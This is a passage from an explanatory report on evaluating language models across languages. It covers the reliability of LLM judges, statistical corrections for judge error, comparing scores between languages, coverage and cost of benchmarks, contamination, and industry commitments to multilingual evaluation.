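- Did people rate at least some of the answers in each language, and how did you choose those people?
- Did you report the statistical uncertainty for each language?
- Did you use more than one judge?
- Would a measure that doesn't use a language model work as well?

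For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where LLM judges are weakest, Kocmi and colleagues left them out and scored translations by their overlap with a human translation. This measure is crude, but it doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of either language.

There is little evidence about the newest judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.6 but did not compare languages. Mehrabi and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 only as a side check. None of these studies compares a frontier model from late 2026, such as Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, with human raters across languages. Newer models may well be better judges, and in the WMT25 task large models did much better than small ones. But Fu and Liu found that consistency did not steadily improve with model size, so an evaluator can't assume that a model with higher benchmark scores will judge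 answers in Hausa fairly.

### Five ways to improve a judge

**Splitting the verdict into narrow questions** has the best evidence. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model list the qualities that matter for a task and write specific questions about each. The judge answered every question with a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for each quality. They then trained a small neural network on human-labelled English examples to turn those averages into a verdict, and used the same network for the other languages.

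The test was whether the judge could tell if an answer or summary stayed faithful to its source. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful texts the judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Qwen3 235B as judge | Plain prompt | RocketEval, an earlier checklist method | Narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
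| Answers based on documents, 4 languages | 76.7% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| News summaries, 8 languages | 70.1% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Amharic summaries only | 54.7% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| Burmese summaries only | 70.2% | 69.2% | 67.7% |

The gains are useful, and the method can be applied without labels in the new language. Some of the improvement over the plain prompt may come from the English training examples, which the plain prompt didn't have. But the Burmese result shows that an evaluator still needs some labels in the new language to find out whether the method helps or hurts. Narrow questions suit faithfulness fairly well, since someone can check a summary claim by claim. Ten small questions may be less able to capture whether a Hausa answer sounds natural.

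**Using several judges** helps less than one might expect. Fu and Liu reported that a majority vote of three open-weight judges was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but more consistent than the best in only two of ten cases. Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may have the same gaps, such as not knowing Igbo proverbs. Disagreement between judges is still a good reason to have a person review the answer.

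Evaluators can also combine one judge's verdicts from several languages. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a vote across languages raised accuracy by about one point on four tests but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. If the judge is weak in most of the languages, its wrong verdicts in those can outnumber its correct verdict in a stronger one.

**Training judges on many languages** has had mixed results. In Fu and Liu's study, Aya Expanse, a general chatbot built for multilingual use, was no more consistent than the other models. This is only indirect evidence about models trained specifically to judge. Sheth and colleagues say that judges fine-tuned for particular languages often do worse than strong English-based ones, and they cite a project whose best multilingual judge learned from English examples alone.

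**Adding references** probably helps most with facts that the judge model hasn't learned. But according to the 2026 survey, judges may ignore a reference and rely on what they learned in training, especially in languages they handle poorly. References also have to follow the right local standard. A judge given the NHS advice as its reference would mark down a German answer for recommending calf wraps.

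**Translating before judging** produced the lowest average agreement with people, 0.32, among the prompts for which Mehrabi and colleagues give results. Giving the judge an expert role produced the highest, 0.48, although two of the three datasets behind these averages contain only English texts. The translation prompt told the judge to translate the text "mentally" and then score it, so a separate translation system might do better. But any translation into English removes the difference between *du* and *Sie* and can turn clumsy Hausa into fluent English, so it is a poor way to judge naturalness.

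### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the overall pass rate, even though individual verdicts stay unreliable. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it rejects.

The judge's observed pass rate is made up of good answers that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

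observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers in both English and Hausa and has a sensitivity of 0.95 in both. In English its specificity is 0.90, but in Hausa it is only 0.50, because the judge misses half of the bad answers. (All these figures are invented.)

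English: (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 = 82%

Hausa: (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 67%

Out of 100 Hausa answers, about 67 are good and 33 are bad. The judge passes 63 of the good answers and 17 of the bad ones, for a total of 80. The two languages looked equal only because the judge was worse at detecting bad answers in Hausa.

A weak judge also makes models look more alike. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula. With the Hausa figures, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 9 points.

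### How many human labels the correction needs

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have marked. These estimates have a margin of error too, and it carries over into the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues give the typical error as roughly

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / (a + b − 1)

where p is the observed pass rate, n the number of answers that only the judge marked, t the corrected pass rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. People have marked m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval.

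The table applies this to the invented example, with people marking a random sample of the answers. The last two rows assume the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | 82% | 67% |
| Margin with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels | ±5 points | ±12 points |
| Margin with 200 human labels and no judge | ±5 points | ±7 points |
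| Human labels needed for ±5 points, with the judge | about 120 | about 870 |
| Human labels needed for ±5 points, without it | about 220 | about 340 |

Using the judge nearly halves the number of human labels needed for a margin of 5 points in English, but it makes the estimate worse in Hausa. An evaluator who can get 200 Hausa labels would do better to report the share of those answers that people passed, without this correction.

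Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The example is unusually favourable because an observed pass rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 give a corrected pass rate of exactly zero, so the interval can only extend upward.

Their formula also implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

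Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them everywhere saves money but can give wrong results. An evaluator who used the English rates for Hausa would report 82% for both languages, which is the mistake the correction was meant to fix. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the judge's error rates can differ even between two models' answers to the same questions in English. When Gemma 4 judged answers to biology questions, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

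Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human pass rate. This makes PPI++ the safer choice when nobody knows how good the judge is in a given language. But PPI++ needs a new sample of human labels for each model, and the sample has to be representative of the whole test. Lee and colleagues' correction can use a sample with a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same.

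Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people marking the Hausa answers don't know when a child needs a malaria test, the corrected pass rate will include their mistakes.

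## Comparing scores between languages

Developers publish exam scores that suggest their best models are almost as good in other languages as in English. Before relying on this comparison, an evaluator needs to know whether something other than the model's ability could have caused the gap between languages, whether chance could explain it, and how the developer combined the scores from many languages into one number.

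### What developers report

Anthropic tests its models on Global MMLU (which it shortens to GMMLU), on the Indian exam questions in MILU, and sometimes on the local exams in INCLUDE. It publishes the averages in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table combines the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which includes all three tests, with Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

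| Model | Card | GMMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages | INCLUDE, 44 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 93.2% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| Fable 5 | September | 93.6% | 92.9% | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 94.0% | 93.0% | Not reported |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, yet their GMMLU scores differ by 0.4 points. Fable 5.1 improves on Fable 5 by the same amount. Anthropic ran GMMLU only once for each score, so the improvement may just be variation between runs. It ran MILU five times and averaged the results, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same score on that test.

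The September card omits INCLUDE, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still covered in July. This is a pity because INCLUDE has the lowest of the three averages and tests regional knowledge that a translated American exam mostly leaves out.

The September card states that "Output quality varies by language" but gives no score for any single language. An average of 94.0% over 42 languages could result from scores of 94.5% in 41 of them and 73.5% in the other.

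Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, is more informative. It covers newer models and gives the GMMLU score in each of 14 languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. Here are six of them:

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
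| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gaps are tiny for the strongest model and much larger for Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest, which an organisation with little money is more likely to use. They are also easy to underestimate, because Haiku's 87.0% in Yoruba is a percentage of its English score, not of the questions. If it got 90% of the questions right in English (an assumed figure, since the page doesn't give it), it got about 78% right in Yoruba, and its error rate more than doubled, from 10% to 22%.

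Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer, although a user in Lagos who got no answer would count that as a failure. The omitted questions make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, but all of Fable 5.2's gaps with English are smaller than that. In the worst case, where the model would have failed every missing Yoruba question and no English questions were missing, its Yoruba gap would be 3.2% instead of 1.5%.

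The page also omits Hausa and Igbo, although GMMLU includes both. The parent in Kano learns nothing from it about Hausa.

Even so, the improvement in low-resource languages is large. For an earlier version of the page, Anthropic used professional translations of MMLU. On that test, the 2025 Claude models reached only 53% to 80% of their English scores in Yoruba and 78% to 91% in Swahili. The change of test set may explain some of the rise since then, but probably not most of it.

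OpenAI publishes less about its current models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has scores on MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages. GPT-5.2 got 91.3% right in Spanish, 88.0% in Swahili and 80.8% in Yoruba, so it made more than twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish. There is no English score for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on multilingual performance, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 is still weaker in Yoruba.

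### What a score near the maximum can show

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The maximum is usually below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%, and one that scores 99% was probably trained on the test.

However, a plateau in scores is not necessarily the maximum. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both average 89.4% over OpenAI's 14 languages, so someone reading that card in December 2025 might have concluded that translated MMLU couldn't measure anything beyond about 90%. Fable 5.1 has since averaged 94.0% on a different translation of the same exam, over a longer list of languages that includes Igbo and Chichewa.

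Saturation also shrinks the score gaps between languages. Suppose a model can answer 90 of a test's 100 questions in both English and Swahili. Of the ten hard questions left, it gets eight right in English and four in Swahili. Its scores are 98% and 94%, so its Swahili score is 96% of its English score, although it got only half as many of the hard questions right in Swahili.

Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so Fable 5.2 must understand the Yoruba of exam questions very well to score as high as it does. But its score is very weak evidence that it writes good Yoruba, because the answer to a GMMLU question is a letter, and the model may do all its reasoning in English before choosing one. In the Igbo study, models that chose the right option often couldn't explain it.

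Anthropic also ran these tests at the maximum effort setting, which lets the model think at length before it answers. If long thinking helps a model make up for weaker Yoruba, the gap will be wider in the quick replies that most people get. Evaluators should use the setting their users will have.

### Gaps that have other causes

A model can score lower in Swahili than in English without giving worse answers in Swahili. Six causes are common enough to check for.

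| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Translation made the wording harder | Have native speakers reword a sample of items, and compare the model's scores on the two versions |
| The answer key is wrong in one language | Have a bilingual expert read the items that the model got right in only one language |
| The instructions and the question are in different languages | Run the test with English instructions and again with local ones |
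| The model answered in the wrong language or script | Identify the language of every answer, and report the mismatches separately |
| The scoring program failed to find the answer | Have people mark a random sample of answers in each language |
| A length limit cut the answer off | Count unfinished answers by language, then raise the limit and run them again |

The expert looking for wrong answer keys should read both the items that the model got right only in English and those it got right only in Swahili. If the expert reads only the first group, the corrections will favour Swahili, as they probably favoured French in Peter and colleagues' study of maths problems.

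Answer extraction can affect scores more than translation does, as it did in that study when a scoring program misread the French numbers. OpenAI instead used a grader model to extract GPT-5.2's final answers. A grader model handles unfamiliar formats better, but it may be less accurate in Yoruba than in Spanish, which would itself create a gap between the two languages' scores. The sample that people mark should therefore include answers scored as right.

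Length limits disadvantage some scripts more than others. Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in Amharic or Burmese than in English. If an explanation takes 600 tokens in English and 1,500 in Amharic, a 1,000-token limit cuts off the Amharic answer before it reaches a conclusion, and the scoring program marks it wrong. Anthropic's June tests allowed 32,768 tokens per response, which is generous for a multiple-choice question, though a model thinking at maximum effort can use many tokens.

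Answers in the wrong language can distort the comparison in either direction. If a multiple-choice question is in Hausa and the model replies in English with the right letter, it gets full marks, although the reply may be useless to the person who asked. On an open-ended test, a judge might fail a correct answer because it is in English. Anthropic advises developers to name the response language in the model's standing instructions, so an evaluator should do the same if the finished product will do so. Anthropic also recommends writing in a language's native script. A Hindi test in Devanagari is therefore poor evidence about Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is how many people write it on their phones.

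### Equally able test-takers

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models existed, because a school exam given in two languages may be harder in one of them. They say a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability on the same scale in every group. Two pupils of equal ability should then have the same expected score in either language.

A single item can break this rule. Differential item functioning means that equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of getting an item right:

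P(right | ability, English) ≠ P(right | ability, Swahili)

The condition "equally able" separates this from an ordinary gap in scores. If Swahili-speaking pupils have had worse maths teaching, they will do worse on most maths items, but the items may still be fair. An item is suspect when it is harder in Swahili than the pupils' results on the rest of the test would predict. PISA's organisers look for such items and can assign an item a separate difficulty value in a country where it is unexpectedly hard or easy.

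A model's score on the other items in the same language can serve as the measure of its ability when checking an item. Its English score would not work for Swahili items, because a model that is weaker in Swahili would do worse than expected on nearly all of them, making them look suspect.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard way of finding these items, sorts test-takers into bands by ability and compares the groups within each band. Here are invented results for one item, which 40 models answered in both languages:

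| Score on the other items in that language | English version | Swahili version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 5 right, 5 wrong | 5 right, 20 wrong |
| Above 80% | 27 right, 3 wrong | 9 right, 6 wrong |

More models are in the lower band in Swahili, because they are weaker in Swahili generally. Within each band, the calculation multiplies English right answers by Swahili wrong ones, and English wrong answers by Swahili right ones. It divides each product by the number of results in the band, adds up the bands and takes the ratio:

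(5 × 20 / 35 + 27 × 6 / 45) / (5 × 5 / 35 + 3 × 9 / 45) = 6.46 / 1.31 ≈ 4.9

A ratio of 1 would mean the item is equally hard in both languages for equally able models. Here the odds of a right answer are about five times as high in English as in Swahili. Without the bands the ratio would be 7.4, so part of the raw difference comes from the models being weaker in Swahili. ETS, a large American testing organisation, treats a ratio above about 1.9 as a large difference if chance can't easily explain it.

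Thellmann and colleagues' study of translation errors resembled an analysis of differential item functioning, but it started from errors that language models had already marked. An analysis of differential item functioning instead uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to find items that nobody has marked.

It is hard to use on models for several reasons. A school exam has thousands of test-takers, while an evaluator may have only a few dozen models, many of them variants of one another that make the same mistakes. The usual significance test also assumes that different people took each version of the test. Finally, a 5% significance test flags about one sound item in twenty, so it would flag roughly 700 of MMLU's 14,000 questions even if all of them were sound.

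The most serious limit is that the method compares each item with the rest of the test, which may also be flawed. If a translator made every Swahili item equally clumsy, all the models' Swahili scores would fall, but the method would treat the models as less able in Swahili and flag no items. Testers deal with this by matching on anchor items, a smaller set that bilingual experts have checked closely and consider equivalent.

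Someone still needs to read each flagged item, because it may contain a mistranslation or it may test something that models have not learned in Swahili, such as the vocabulary of contract law. Deleting every flagged item unread would remove some that reveal the weaknesses the test was supposed to find.

### A paired comparison

Once the items are sound, the evaluator can ask whether chance explains the gap. Suppose a model answers 400 parallel items in English and Swahili (invented results):

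| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 290 | 50 |
| Wrong in English | 30 | 30 |

It scores 340/400 = 85% in English and 320/400 = 80% in Swahili. The 290 items it got right in both languages and the 30 it got wrong in both don't contribute to the gap, which depends only on the 80 items where the results differ:

gap = (50 − 30) / 400 = 5 points

The margin for a 95% interval is

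1.96 × √( 50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² / 400 ) / 400 = 1.96 × √79 / 400 ≈ 4.4 points

The interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The model is probably worse in Swahili, but the difference could be trivial or large.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 5.3 points and an interval from −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because hard items tend to be hard in both languages, so their difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. This is the main statistical advantage of parallel items. Tests with different questions in each language, such as INCLUDE, allow only the wider interval.

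The interval depends on both the gap and the number of items that are right in only one language. If 25 items were right only in English and 5 only in Swahili, the gap would still be 5 points, but the interval would be 2.4 to 7.6. With 110 and 90 items, the interval would be −1.9 to 11.9.

Some of these changes have nothing to do with language, because many models answer the same question differently when asked twice. Running the English test twice helps estimate how many. If 40 items change between two English runs, perhaps half of the 80 changes between English and Swahili are ordinary inconsistency. Small GMMLU gaps from a single run may therefore be noise, which averaging several runs in each language reduces.

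For the strongest models, the gaps may be too small for any existing test to detect. Fable 5.2's Spanish score is about 0.2 points below its English score. Even if its results differed between the two languages on only 2% of items, a test would need about 1.96² × 0.02 / 0.002² ≈ 19,000 items to distinguish that gap from zero, while MMLU has 14,000.

Comparing many languages with English also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 14 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share the English results, but the risk is still high. A simple and rather strict correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by 14, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 2.91. The Swahili interval then runs from −1.5 to 11.5. An evaluator who was interested in Swahili from the start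 can use the narrower interval, but one who tested 14 languages and then picked out Swahili should use the wider one.

### One number for many languages

Whoever buys or releases a model usually wants one figure, and the choice of figure can decide which model wins. Suppose that a service has 100,000 users, of whom 80,000 write in English, 15,000 in Swahili and 5,000 in Yoruba. It tests two models (all figures invented):

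| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 91% |
| Swahili | 84% | 88% |
| Yoruba | 70% | 82% |
| Equal weights | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Weighted by users | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Worst language | 70% | 82% |

Model A has the higher average score across users, while Model B has the higher average across languages and the higher score in its worst language. We can't tell from the scores which of these matters more.

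Equal weights give a Yoruba speaker here sixteen times as much influence as an English speaker. They also make the result depend on which languages the test makers happened to include. Adding ten European languages to a test will normally raise a model's average even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging over many languages also hides poor performance in one of them. GPT-5.2 averages 89.4% over OpenAI's 14 languages and 90.0% without Yoruba, so including Yoruba lowers the average by only 0.6 points, even though the model makes twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish.

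Weighting scores by number of users suits a service meant to give as many good answers as possible. But the evaluator has to decide whether to count all of a language's speakers or only the people who already use the service in that language. If Yoruba speakers get poor answers, they may switch to English or leave, and then Yoruba counts for less because the model is bad at it. Counting speakers avoids this, although many of them may never use a chatbot.

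The worst-language score suits cases where no group should fall below a minimum, such as health advice from a government. It is also the noisiest of the three, because the lowest of many scores is usually low partly by chance. If a model is equally good in 14 languages and each score has a typical error of 2 points, the lowest will be about 3.4 points too low on average. The lowest score may also belong to the language with the worst translation. Before rejecting a model because of its worst language, an evaluator should test that language again with new items and have a native speaker read the answers the model got wrong.

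## How far evaluation can be scaled

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives good answers in every language it supports, whatever people ask. Whether one testing programme could support that claim depends partly on how much testing anyone can pay for and staff. It also depends on whether a list of tests, however long, is evidence about uses that are not on the list.

### What the existing tests cover

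Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks that together cover 219 languages, about 3% of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while many languages appear in only one. The paper gives the share of these languages as 36% and their number as 48, but 48 is 22% of 219, so the true share is unclear.

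The gap is wider in the kinds of task tested. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests in one to three. In the group with the fewest resources, translation and classifying texts (for example, as positive or negative) make up over half of the testing, and safety about 1%. A developer could truthfully say it had tested a model in such a language even if none of the tests asked the model for advice.

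Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of the test material is translated from English, whereas Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translated. Both figures can be right because Wu and colleagues counted each benchmark once, while Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each pairing of a dataset with a language. Under the second method, a test translated into 40 languages counts 40 times. Most benchmarks are produced locally in a few languages, but most of the language coverage comes from translation.

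Benchmark builders have also favored domains where text was easy to get. In Wu and colleagues' collection, news accounted for 17% of the benchmarks and social media for 13.3%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law. Model developers use few of the benchmarks that exist. Of 23 model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues checked, about eight reported no multilingual test, and only four reported safety results in languages other than English.

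### The price of asking people

A more even programme might cover 50 languages with 300 prompts in each. Three people rate every answer, a rating takes five minutes, and raters earn $20 an hour. (All these figures are assumptions.) For one model version, that means:

50 × 300 × 3 = 45,000 ratings

45,000 × 5 minutes = 3,750 hours

3,750 × $20 = $75,000

This is very little for a company that trains leading models, but 300 prompts are too few to measure each use of a model separately. If a model passes 80% of them, the margin of error for one language is about 4.5 points either way. Dividing the prompts among ten uses, such as health, law and schoolwork, leaves 30 for each and widens the margin to 14 points. Each use needs its own 300 prompts to give a useful result, and the developer has to repeat the work for every new version of the model.

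| Programme in 50 languages | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One general test, one model version | 3,750 | $75,000 |
| Ten uses, one model version | 37,500 | $750,000 |
| Ten uses, six versions a year | 225,000 | $4.5 million |

The table doesn't include the time needed to write the prompts. Liu and colleagues' translators needed about nine person-days per language just to localise two existing tests. At that rate, localising the tests into 50 languages would take about 3,700 hours, as long as the first round of rating.

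Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in their collection cost more than $11 million over four years, though they write "tens of millions" in their abstract. They assume a cost of ten cents per example, which implies about 110 million examples. That may be too much for a news headline that a program copied and labelled, and it is far too little for a question that a nurse wrote and sourced, so the total is a poor guide to what good tests cost.

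### What runs out first

Money and the number of ratings aren't the main limits for a large developer. Karya, an Indian data company, says it delivered 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages in three weeks. These figures match those in the PARIKSHA study, and 90,000 evaluations is twice the number of ratings in the $75,000 programme. At five minutes per evaluation, about 60 people working full time could complete them in three weeks.

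Experts are much harder to find than ordinary speakers. The largest programme in the table needs 4,500 hours a year in each language, or two and a half full-time jobs. Plenty of Hausa speakers could judge whether an answer is clear, but if a tenth of the hours concern medicine, 450 hours a year must come from Hausa-speaking nurses and doctors, who also have patients to treat. The shortage is worse in more specialised fields. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that testing for chemical or biological risks requires deep expertise and native fluency in every language tested. It recommends full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety check for the rest.

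Hiring more people doesn't produce an agreed standard either. British and American guidance on ibuprofen would still differ however many paediatricians were hired. Each added country also needs more answer keys, which someone has to keep up to date.

The pace of releases matters most in languages with plenty of raters. Three weeks of rating fits between two versions of a model, but writing rubrics and finding experts for ten uses may take too long. Anthropic published system cards for new models in June, July and September 2026, so a team that took four months to report would be describing a model that already had a successor. In Hausa or Yoruba, a shortage of qualified people will probably limit evaluation before the release schedule does.

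### Fewer ratings and fewer questions

An LLM judge checked against a sample of human ratings saves the most effort where human raters are easiest to find. In the earlier hypothetical example, a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in English but increased it in Hausa. Researchers also have to check the judge against human judgments or a reliable answer key. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* lists a judge's own repeated verdicts among the checks researchers use, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

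Another way to save effort is to drop questions that reveal little. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, P, the model's chance of getting the item right, is 0.5. The information the item provides about the model is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.05 when P is 0.95. An evaluator can therefore keep the items near the models' level and drop the rest. Fuller versions of the formula add a guessing rate and a discrimination value, which measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones.

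If items had the same difficulty and discrimination in every language, an evaluator could choose them from English results and use them in Swahili. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether these values stay the same, using about a hundred smaller models on MGSM in 11 languages and Global MMLU in seven. They estimated each item's values separately in every language. Between two languages, the rankings of items by difficulty had an average correlation of about 0.5, and the rankings by discrimination only about 0.1. The correlation for difficulty also varied by language pair. It was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

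Dhar and colleagues then kept the most informative half of the items. On MGSM, selecting by difficulty alone produced a model ranking that correlated at 0.97 with the full test's, even for models they had not used to choose the items. But half the test is bound to resemble the whole. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), a random half would reach about 0.99. On Global MMLU, they report a correlation of 1.000 from sets of about 33 questions, which is hard to believe because chance alone should have changed the ranks of some of the 103 models. Adding discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.83, and adding guessing as well lowered it to 0.69.

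So the simplest method does best, and it may do no better than random selection. The chosen items also suit the average model in the study, which had fewer than 20 billion parameters. A leading model would get nearly all of them right, so they would reveal little about it. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best model's Telugu is good enough to use.

### Predicting the score in an untested language

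Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, predicted scores in languages they had not used to fit their statistical model. They had native speakers adapt 100 existing English templates for school maths problems to 14 other languages. A program can change the names and numbers in each template. They then tested open-weight models and related the results to each model's size, whether it reasoned before answering, how much web text exists in the language and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English.

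Each test of the predictions left out one language and predicted its scores from the others. The prediction for a particular model was off by 6.0 points on average, compared with about 9.8 for simply using averages. Adding results from just ten templates in the left-out language reduced the error to 4.2 points.

The formula is useful for deciding where to test first. If it predicts a score of 40% in a language, raters aren't needed to establish that the model isn't ready. It is much less useful for choosing between models, because a buyer who needs one for Estonian has to know whether a particular model does unusually well or badly in Estonian. The language features explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the cases in which a particular model did unusually well or badly in a particular language. For example, the formula predicted that Apertus 70B would score 75%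 in English, but the model scored 23%.

The results also cover only arithmetic, which Enevoldsen and colleagues chose because its answers are the same everywhere. They warn that results may differ in other subjects. A formula based on grammar and web pages could not predict, for example, whether a model gives correct advice on when to test a child for malaria.

Predictions from published results are worse. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches research papers and estimates missing scores in six kinds of task. The system used GPT-4.1, now an old model. Its average error was about 10 points on a scale of 100, and when asked which model or language would do best, it was right 21.6% of the time. Its error was still 9.4 points when the papers it could search covered the right language and model family, compared with 11.7 when the evidence came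 only from distant languages, so missing languages are only part of the problem. Published scores may also be hard to use because papers test different versions of a model in different ways.

### Sharing the tests

A public benchmark saves its users from each having to write good questions, but its mistakes affect all of them. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited MILU, the Indian exam benchmark that Anthropic reports, and found enough faults to release a corrected version, MILU-1.5. In a second benchmark, IndicIFEval, the questions written directly in Indian languages had substantially more faults than the translated ones. Writing questions directly in a language makes them more relevant, but someone still has to check them.

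Public tests also leak into training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues reworded items from several benchmarks and looked for models that did better on the original wording, which suggests they had memorised it. They flagged 45.5% of model-language pairs on MGSM, but only 1.7% on Global MMLU, 1.0% on INCLUDE and none on MILU.

The newer tests look cleaner, but the last three figures are lower than expected even without leaks. Uppadhyay and colleagues flagged a combination when its result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, so the method should have flagged about 5% of clean combinations by accident. Finding so few suggests that the method is too cautious and may miss real leaks. They also warn that it works less well in low-resource languages, where the rewording is poorer. A shared test therefore needs an owner who corrects it and adds new items for years, and this work is harder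 to fund than a launch.

### The New Delhi commitments

Several leading developers have promised to do more of this work under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian organisations Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

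The companies made two voluntary commitments. One is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune (2026). The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to ensure that systems work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", including by developing evaluations for under-represented languages.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the second commitment as the first of its kind but point out that it isn't binding and could become a box-ticking exercise. They want evaluators independent of the companies, detailed results published regularly, and local experts to help design the tests. They also argue that testing isn't enough, because a company can accurately measure how poor its model's Tagalog is without improving it.

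It is hard to tell what the signatories have delivered since. Anthropic publishes scores for 14 languages, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has no multilingual section. The Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its July brief, which offers advice on testing but no results. In September, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reported a separate pledge by 60 organisations to provide safe and effective AI services in more of the world's languages. None of this is a progress report on the New Delhi promise, although companies may have done work they haven't published.

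### Can a test show that a chatbot is good in general?

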